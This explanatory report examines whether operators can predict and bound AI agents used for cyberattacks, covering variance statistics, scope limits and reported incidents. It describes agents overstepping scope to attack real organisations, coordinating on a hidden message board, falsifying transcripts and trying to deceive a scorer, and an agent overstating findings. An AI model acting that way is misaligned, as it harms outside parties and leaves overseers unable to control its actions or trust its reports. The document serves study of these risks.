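# Can operators predict and bound what generative AI models do in offensive use?

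## What does it mean to predict or bound a model's behaviour in offensive use?

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or sound in response to instructions. Some people who break into computer networks, with or without the owner's permission, use large language models, which write text and program code. They don't know exactly what a model will do when they use it against a target. Predicting its behaviour means stating beforehand what will probably happen, while bounding it means naming a value that the harm, or the probability of harm, will not exceed. Being able to predict a model's behaviour helps surprisingly little with bounding it.

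### Why the same instruction can lead to different results

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Strictly speaking, as Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, point out, developers train it only to predict the next word from the words before it. When a user enters an instruction (the prompt), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The surrounding software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

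$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt asks which of two machines to examine first, and the model gives the first machine a probability of 70% and the second 30%. Two runs from the same prompt can choose different machines, and because every later probability depends on the text so far, the rest of their output can differ too. Operators can adjust how evenly probability is spread across the options with a setting called temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, which in principle removes chance. In practice, repeated runs can still vary substantially under settings that users expect to be deterministic, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command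 and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports in a review of 240 documented test practices. Even a repeatable answer to one prompt wouldn't show how the model will answer a slightly different one. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour.

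A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal, a set of tools and a program that runs in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or query a server. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Richard and colleagues also count memory among the parts of an agent. They distinguish the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system in which agents work alongside people and other agents.

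Because an agent works in a loop, an operator has to predict a whole chain of actions, in which each step sets the conditions for the next. If an agent takes the usual option with a probability of 98% at each of fifty steps, it follows the usual path throughout in only 36% of runs. Part of the input is also unknown when the run begins, because the agent fetches it along the way, and fetched text can act on the model as an instruction. If the agent has a lasting memory, then after a week of work it is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even though its software is unchanged.

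### Who the operators are

Offensive use means using a model to gain access to a target, or to disrupt, deceive or damage it, with or without authorisation. The operator is whoever sets the model to the task and is responsible for the result. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) sorts attackers into six groups, from states to disgruntled insiders, and warns that they overlap, because some criminal organisations consist of state hackers working on the side. A coarser division is enough for this report, and it includes people whom Lohn had no reason to list as a threat.

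According to Lohn, states and their armed forces are the only threat actors that can claim to use offensive cyber capabilities legitimately. They are also buying AI agents. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. A military operator needs to know that an attack will have its intended effect on the chosen target without affecting, for example, a hospital on the same network. Military lawyers have begun to ask what this requires. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) followed a US Cyber Command legal conference and lists ten questions, the first of which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

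Authorised testers attack systems in order to protect them. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network under contract and reports the weaknesses, while an evaluator has a model attack mock targets to learn what it could do if others used it. The penetration tester has to know whether the agent will keep to the contract. The evaluator also has to know whether the model's behaviour in the test represents its behaviour elsewhere, and whether the test itself will stay contained. Containment is a current concern. Richard and colleagues cite failures in cyber evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, disclosed in July 2026.

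Criminals mostly want money. They need to know whether an attack will pay and whether it will lead the police to them, but they have little reason to care about an upper limit on the victim's losses. The model's developers and the network's defenders do want that limit, but they neither write the instruction nor watch the run. Much of the vocabulary of AI safety fits this case badly, because a criminal operator intends the harm. For example, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, and expressly excludes intentional harm from the definition.

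### Predictable, reliable, understandable

Diplomats and researchers worked on defining these terms for autonomous weapons before language models became widespread. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), begins with two demands on military AI. It should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons.

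A system is technically predictable if it performs in the field as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions in a particular deployment. An agent that breaks into seven out of ten networks in both rehearsal and real operations has high technical predictability, but its operator may have no idea which machine it will access next. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes research on anticipating overall indicators such as performance and safety, which mostly helps with technical predictability.

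Predictability is different from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes in passing that a system that fails can be perfectly predictable, so long as people know when it will fail. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, measure predictability by how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they count correct outcomes as well as errors. A system may do exactly what its design implies and still surprise everyone when deployed, which matters more for attacks than predictable failure does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies Taddeo and colleagues' argument to language models and adds that unpredictability may be inherent in these models, but thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

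How well an operator can predict or bound a model's behaviour depends on more than the model. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the institute's finding that predictability and understandability are neither fixed nor universally measurable, because they vary with how well the user understands the system and with the environment. An agent that is fairly predictable to the engineer who built it, on a network she knows, can be opaque to a client's night-shift staff.

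Even the engineer sees the model largely from outside. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) quotes Holland Michel's description of a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people know while the process between them stays hidden. Richard and colleagues think this describes today's most capable models, in that evaluators choose inputs and observe outputs. Interpretability research studies a model's internal computation, looking for causes or signs of its behaviour in the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers hope to recognise a dangerous tendency before it appears in any test, and to learn something about how the model would respond to inputs that no tester has tried.

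### Five things to predict about one penetration test

Suppose a manufacturer hires a security firm to test its office network. The contract allows the testers to try to reach the customer database overnight. It excludes the production-line computers and every machine belonging to a supplier whose systems share the network, and it bars the testers from interrupting the business. The firm gives the job to an AI agent.

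Whether the agent can reach the database at all is a question of capability. A single success in rehearsal shows that it can, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot, because it might have succeeded with a different instruction, more time or better tools. Ordinary software testing has the same limit, since tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none.

The firm will also want to know where the agent usually starts, how long it usually takes and how often it gives up. A single rehearsal is only one sample from the distribution of its possible runs. Richard and colleagues imagine two military staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system and get different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. They argue that anyone who wants to judge the system has to measure how much such plans vary.

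Whether the agent stays in scope, meaning within the targets and actions that the operator has authorised, is a separate matter from its skill. The agent may find login details on a client's office machine that also open a supplier's server. Logging in to the supplier's server is technically almost the same action as logging in to the client's, but the contract covers only the client's. Richard and colleagues give a military example in which two proposals to reassign a unit look alike to a tester who sorts cases by type, but one moves a maintenance unit between support areas and the other removes the main force's screen an hour before the force is due to move. They warn that a system exercises whatever authority its tools make possible, with or without a commander's explicit permission. Alignment would not guarantee that the agent stays in scope either. Anwar and colleagues call a system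 aligned when it is "trying" to behave as intended, and stress that it can still fail for lack of ability. By that definition, an agent that tries to stay in scope but mistakes the supplier's server for the client's would be aligned and still out of scope.

Rehearsals can also miss what the agent does rarely. Suppose that in one run out of a thousand, the agent deletes the customer database when it should only have shown that it had read access. A firm that rehearses fifty times has a 95% chance of never seeing the deletion.

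The last thing to predict or bound is the consequences in the world, and for this the firm has to know the factory at least as well as it knows the agent. Suppose the agent queries an old server that is in scope during the night, and the server crashes under the load. Nobody has told the testers that the production line gets its schedule from that server, and in the morning the line stands still. Taddeo and colleagues have this sort of case in mind when they write of outcomes that are formally correct, unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment. The problem is older than AI. Lohn mentions hackers who probe systems out of curiosity and cause damage by accident.

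Whether an agent stays in scope depends on the steps it takes, so an operator cannot predict this from the expected result alone. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that the overall behaviour of an intelligent system is often predictable without its intermediate steps, just as people can usually predict the outcome of a physical process without following each atom. This seems right for capability and usual behaviour, and the firm may have excellent grounds to expect that the agent will reach the database by morning. But two runs can deliver the same database even if one of them goes through the supplier's server, and a tester who grades only the result will give both full marks.

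### Forecast, estimate and upper bound

Suppose the firm rehearses 200 times on a copy of the network. The agent reaches the database in 140 runs and never leaves scope.

The firm can use this to make a forecast, a statement of what will probably happen, such as "tonight's run will reach the database and stay in scope." Even a very good forecast can turn out wrong. According to IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, there are only degrees of predictability, which can in theory be expressed as a probability. The firm's estimate, a measured value with a margin of error, is that the agent succeeds in 70% of runs, give or take about six percentage points.

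An upper bound is a stronger kind of statement. If the true chance of leaving scope were 1.5% per run, the probability of 200 clean runs in a row would be just under 5%. The firm can therefore state with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1.5%, but only if the runs are independent draws from one stable process and the real network differs from the copy in no way that matters to the agent. According to the analysis by Richard and colleagues, both assumptions are shaky for agents. Errors that depend on one another can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is, and an agent that retains information from earlier runs is not drawing from a stable process.

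Even if the assumptions hold, the 1.5% figure limits only how often excursions happen. A firm with 300 clients a year could stay within that limit and still see four or five. The rehearsals contain no information about how bad each one might be.

Suppose 499 out of 500 runs do no damage and the other one stops the factory for a week, costing €5 million. The forecast "no damage tonight" is then right 99.8% of the time. But the average cost per run is still €10,000, and there is about a two-in-three chance that 200 rehearsals will all pass without damage. The firm also couldn't learn from those quiet runs whether the bad one would cost €5 million or €50 million. The forecast describes the typical run, so it can't put a ceiling on harm, which depends on the rare, worst runs.

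An upper bound on a model's behaviour has to rest on a fact that holds in every run. If no connection exists between the agent's machine and the supplier's server, the agent cannot log in there, whatever tokens the model generates. The International Committee of the Red Cross paper *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* recommends limits of this kind for autonomous systems in general, because restricting the task, environment, time and area of operation makes the consequences of use more predictable. Richard and colleagues take a similar position on testing. They argue that the documented record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims are still achievable where the methods mature, such as claims about a restricted mission, constraints that software enforces during the run, and measured variation between runs.

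Such limits also rest on assumptions. The old server example shows that one of them is likely to fail, namely that an agent can't affect a system it isn't connected to. The production line would have stopped even if the firm had cut every connection between it and the agent, because the agent never accessed the line directly.

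## What have models done when they were set to attack?

The manufacturer and its overnight test were fictional. Since late 2025, AI developers, security companies and a British government institute have published detailed accounts of real runs. Some describe spies and criminals whose models reported more success than they had achieved. In others, evaluators told agents to attack mock targets and later found that the agents had also attacked real ones.

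### Attacks that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its Claude-based programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its activity. In one sequence Claude looked for a weakness, prepared the attack and carried it out over one to four hours, while the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it.

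These figures measure labour, and the people kept much of the control. They chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Operators who work like this don't have to predict every step, because the agent stops for approval where a mistake would harm them most.

The attackers had more trouble with the results Claude gave them. Anthropic found that it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, for instance by claiming login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic gives no rate for either. But an estimate of the campaign's success based on Claude's own reports would have been too high, and the attackers had to check every result it claimed. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it was judging the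 models of 2025.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could study another operator unusually closely because the operator's own agent had put the operator's entire home directory on the internet. The agent did this by starting a file server in response to a chat message. The exposed files included access keys, target lists and logs of the agent's sessions. The operator had otherwise taken some care to remove such traces.

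The logs help assess a report that a model changed targets without being asked. On 7 May 2026 the agent, which ran on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, tried to break into installations of one software product and failed. It then gave up on that product, compared ten product families and targeted a different one with far more installations. Unit 42 recovered no instruction from the operator after the initial task, so the agent appears to have switched on its own, though a later message could be missing from the recovered data. The operator had also equipped the agent to search the internet for vulnerable systems, so choosing targets was probably part of its task. The session is therefore weak evidence that the agent exceeded its instructions, but much better evidence that the operator couldn't have named its eventual targets in advance.

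Neither attempt gained access to a system. Out of 25,209 candidate systems in China, the agent sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. It found three running a vulnerable version, but none met the other conditions for the attack. The operator did the confirmed damage by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on eleven systems elsewhere. Unit 42 still thinks the agent failed narrowly, because only the targets' settings stopped it.

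Unit 42 built its own test agent, Zealot, which was similarly erratic. The technology news site DigitalToday reports that Zealot secured lasting access to a machine it had taken over, which was not part of its mission. At other times it kept pursuing irrelevant goals until people intervened.

More recent attackers have had more success. In November 2026 Unit 42 reported that attackers had used Cairn, an open-source agent framework, to breach semiconductor, defence and civil-society targets autonomously. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The NCSC adds that the attacks targeted old weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have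 enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits. The government hasn't named the tools or completed a forensic investigation, so it is too early to count this as an AI-enabled attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test that did not include it as a target. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI meant every agent to work in isolation.

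Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to tasks that were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the software through the specified vulnerability. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on one unsanctioned message board.

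Within hours the agents on the board could work out the flag for any task. But they had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would read the transcript of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They tried to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. The investigators conclude that this was the main motive for the attack, rather than stealing answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

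About 700 agents took part in the attack, at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched but more than half of those that used the board. Wijk and colleagues charted 533 agents on the board as the attack grew, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but cited the usefulness of the board's research and a wish to help their "peers" as reasons for joining.

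The share depends so much on which group one counts because the agents influenced one another. After one agent found a way in and a second reproduced it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. A firm that tested one agent at a time, as in the example of the 200 clean runs, could have recorded a perfect score and learned nothing about this risk, because there would have been no board or group attack for the agent to find and join.

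Some of this evidence is less solid than it looks. The investigators spent six days on site and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found that the agents under study had falsified entries to show a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and aimed at the automatic scorer, but it could also have misled the investigators, who were reading the same transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

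The attack tailed off on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why so many stopped at once. The agents had also found little about the scorer at Hugging Face, so the remaining ones had less reason to continue. OpenAI had intended to limit the agents by isolating them, but that isolation had failed days earlier.

### Evaluations connected to the internet

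Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a misconfiguration had left another company's test environment connected to the open internet. The agents had permission to attack, and only isolation from the internet was supposed to confine their attacks to mock targets.

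*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by the security company Sophos, describes incidents in which three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on even after recognising that it had reached production systems. Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, but then argued itself back into the view that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. One incident per model is too little evidence to show that newer models are more careful. The harm was also hard to confine, as a software package that reached a public registry during one of the evaluations affected 15 systems.

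In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security also reports this.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, provides the clearest count. It describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, the instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain what the agents could and couldn't do on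 the open internet.

In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance. Nobody had set up monitoring of the runs themselves, and AISI's security staff noticed the activity through general monitoring of network traffic.

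The totals hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Ten runs out of 122 give an estimate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. The interval shows how much the result could vary by chance if AISI had drawn 122 independent runs from the same mixture of models, ranges, instructions and settings. Because the estimate pools all the models, it is too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for the others.

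The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering cooperation, along with accounts and files for others to reuse, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. A realistic interval is therefore probably wider than 4% to 15%.

The 8% rate was measured under unusual conditions and is not the failure rate of a product. AISI had removed classifiers that the public versions of these models include, and the agents were asked to break in, which most customers don't request. Some tasks were also misconfigured in a way that may have provoked the behaviour. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within scope. Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they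 needed to solve the task as intended. Given these conditions, AISI declines to say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

For some operators, though, a test without safeguards is more relevant. The operator Unit 42 studied ran DeepSeek in a framework with no built-in safety layer, and Unit 42 suspects the operator chose the model because it was permissive. Such an operator can't count on a provider's filters, like those on the public versions of Mythos 5, to stop an agent that strays. AISI's percentages don't transfer to DeepSeek, however, which may be more or less likely to stray than Mythos 5.

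### Simulated attacks outside the scope

After the summer AISI built a simulation modelled on the incidents and ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in it before the public release. AISI also simulated the targets outside the scope, so agents could attack them without touching a live system. The cyber classifiers were again off. On 28 September AISI announced that Astra conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks reach victims by corrupting software they rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI had used a smaller set of tests for it.

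Unclear instructions explain only part of this. After AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Eastern Eye reports that it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden. Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably not written by a person. A penetration tester who relies on the agent to ask before it does anything drastic would need a person available to answer.

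AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, according to Help Net Security. If Astra recognised that the environment was artificial, it may have behaved differently from how it would on a real network. A model may attack more freely where no one can be hurt, or hold back because it detects a test, so the results could err in either direction. AISI therefore says only that it is possible Astra would attempt the same outside a simulation.

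OpenAI's own test of much the same tendency had produced the opposite ranking. The company built the test, also in response to the Hugging Face attack, to measure how often a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. An operator would have expected Astra to be far safer than its predecessor after reading only that announcement, but considerably worse after reading only AISI's results.

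Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, didn't find the drop to zero encouraging. The newsletter Transformer quotes him as saying it looked like "whack-a-mole", in which developers suppress specific misbehaviour but leave the underlying drives in place. AISI's results fit that reading but don't prove it, because the two tests used different tasks, and a model can be careful in one setting and reckless in another without a hidden drive behind both.

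### Had anyone expected this?

Ajeya Cotra, another of the three investigators, wrote after the Hugging Face report that she had at first fundamentally misunderstood the incident. She had thought a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal answers. She was surprised by how many agents there were, how much they communicated, what they were trying to achieve, and their willingness to fail their own tasks to benefit the group. The research into altering transcripts also surprised her. Some readers were not surprised. One suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it.

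Much of this disagreement comes from people addressing different questions. Cotra already pictured agents that broke out and cheated, but she was wrong about their number, organisation and aim. She formed that picture after OpenAI had announced the attack, and her critics wrote later still. Whether anyone could have foreseen the attack depends on what people knew before July.

*AI agents spontaneously turn to cyberattacks when given business tasks* (2026), from March, describes two tests in which agents were given ordinary office work. One agent lacked permission to open a document and used forgery to get past the access controls. Another disabled the security software that was blocking a download. Nobody had asked for either step. The security company Irregular warned in *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* that an agent could take significant offensive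 action against its own owner without direction from its designers or from an attacker. By August, Schneier had been calling this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026).

AISI is a good test case because it had already measured how often models cheat. On 21 July it announced that every model it had tested tried to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations, meaning that the model pursued its goal through an action that was out of scope or expressly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Four days after the announcement, agents in AISI's own tests began to act against real people. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by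 its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

So AISI had good reason to expect that some agents would break the rules, but its figures were a poor guide to which ones would do so on the live internet. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher cheating rate than Mythos Preview, but it went after real targets in only 1 of 35 runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43. The comparison is loose, because Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are different models and the definition of cheating includes much milder acts than attacking real targets. An operator in July would still have had to make a comparison like this, and would have wrongly expected GPT-5.6 Sol to go after real targets more often.

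The severity was even harder to foresee. AISI says that it had never before seen an agent target real people with social engineering, and that the behaviour went further than it had anticipated. None of the earlier warnings named Hugging Face or an open-source volunteer, or gave a date or a number of agents. The critics are right that the kind of act was foreseeable if "kind" means that an agent under pressure will sometimes take a prohibited route that is open to it. Their case weakens as the description of what the agents did becomes more specific. AISI's simulation has a related weakness, because it tests for failures that have already happened. AISI calls detecting unprecedented failures an urgent and open technical question.

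AISI has also misjudged how capable the models would become. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that their safeguards were off, no human defenders responded, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI chose most of these conditions itself, so only the configuration error might help explain why its prediction failed.

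An operator can still cut an agent's connections, as in the factory example, without predicting which strangers it would choose or how it would approach them. According to its incident report, AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

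## How much does the same model's behaviour vary from run to run?

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs. Some of that variation may come from differences between the tasks. But a model can also behave differently on the same task, so an operator who has watched one rehearsal doesn't know whether it was typical.

### Where the differences come from

Operators can't always control the random draw of each token, the most familiar source of variation between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to use the providers' defaults for the reasoning models they tested, which write out their working before they answer, because those models had no temperature setting.

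Even at temperature zero, the same text can produce slightly different token scores. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor may add in a different order depending on how it schedules its work and how many other customers' requests it is handling. An operator who rents access to a model can't control the scheduling or the number of requests. The differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. But a long run has many chances for such a tie, and any one of them could lead the model to name a different machine.

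People also word the same instruction differently. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, and found that some models were much more sensitive to the rewording than others. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%. The researchers call this counterintuitive, because a failed tool, unlike a reworded instruction, is a real obstacle.

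### A thousand chances to leave scope

Small differences matter more as runs get longer. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving scope at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it completes 1,000 steps without leaving scope is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that stays in scope at 99.9% of its steps still leaves it in 63% of its 1,000-step runs. For 99% of these runs to stay in scope, the chance of leaving it at each step would have to be about one in 100,000.

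In practice the steps aren't independent, because everything the agent has done so far is part of the input to its next step. Once it has logged in to the supplier's server, its input contains the server's address, the login details and whatever justification the agent wrote. Another excursion is then probably more likely than the first one was. An agent might also misread the contract at the start and carry the mistake through the whole run. The same average rate of 0.1% per step can therefore produce very different results:

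| How the excursions fall | Clean runs | Average excursions in a run that isn't clean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exactly one in every run, at a random step | 0% | 1 |
| Independent steps | 37% | 1.6 |
| Half the runs have a rate of 0.2%, the other half never stray | 57% | 2.3 |
| One run in 1,000 strays at every step, the others never | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Every row averages one excursion per run. When excursions cluster, more runs have none, but the runs that do have them have more on average. Clustering is therefore better for a client who would cancel the contract over a single excursion, but worse for one who mainly fears a single ruinous run.

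Counting whole runs is therefore safer for the firm than estimating a run's risk from the risk of each step, because the 1.5% limit from its 200 clean rehearsals doesn't depend on how the steps within a run are related. But that limit applies only to runs of the same length. A week-long operation gives the agent far more opportunities to stray than a one-night rehearsal, and the firm can't convert the one-night limit into a week-long one without knowing how excursions cluster.

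### Errors that recur and errors that don't

An operator can plan around a mistake that an agent makes every time. Suppose ten machines on a network are vulnerable and two agents report how many they found. The first reports 14 in every run, so an operator who has worked with it for a while can subtract four. The second reports 6 in half its runs and 14 in the rest. Its average is correct, but the operator can't correct an individual report without knowing which kind of run produced it.

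Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical formula to separate these two kinds of error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far single answers scatter around that average. Error is squared bias plus variance. The first agent has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its error is 16. The second also has an error of 16, all of it variance. The third has an error of 20, of which 16 is squared bias and 4 is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance's share of total error, so the three agents are 0%, 100% and 20% incoherent. For multiple-choice questions, they applied the same idea to the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

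The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question in most experiments, from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. On all of these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

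Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. But when they raised the models' reasoning budget, a setting that allows more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that models often reason for longer because they have already gone wrong, and that a larger budget can help them catch mistakes. Operators may therefore want to stop and inspect a run that takes much longer than usual.

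Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise without a model becoming more erratic. If a larger model reduced the third agent's bias from 4 to 1 and left its variance at 4, its error would fall from 20 to 5 while its incoherence rose from 20% to 80%. Its reports would be more accurate on average but just as scattered as before. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern on the hardest questions, where bias fell faster with size than variance did.

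Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The attack on Hugging Face fits this view poorly, because hundreds of agents worked towards the same unwanted aim. But Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks rewarded the right thing, and they worry that bias would dominate where the training objective is badly specified. The attack fits that exception better, because OpenAI's agents were trying to satisfy a scorer on tasks that nobody could solve as intended.

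Asking a model the same question several times and averaging the answers can reduce variance. When the researchers did this, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so the average of four answers had a quarter of the variance of a single answer. A military planner who wants advice can easily do this, but an agent in the middle of an attack usually can't, because the target doesn't return to its earlier state between attempts.

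### Has consistency improved with skill?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models, run as agents, attempted research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each.

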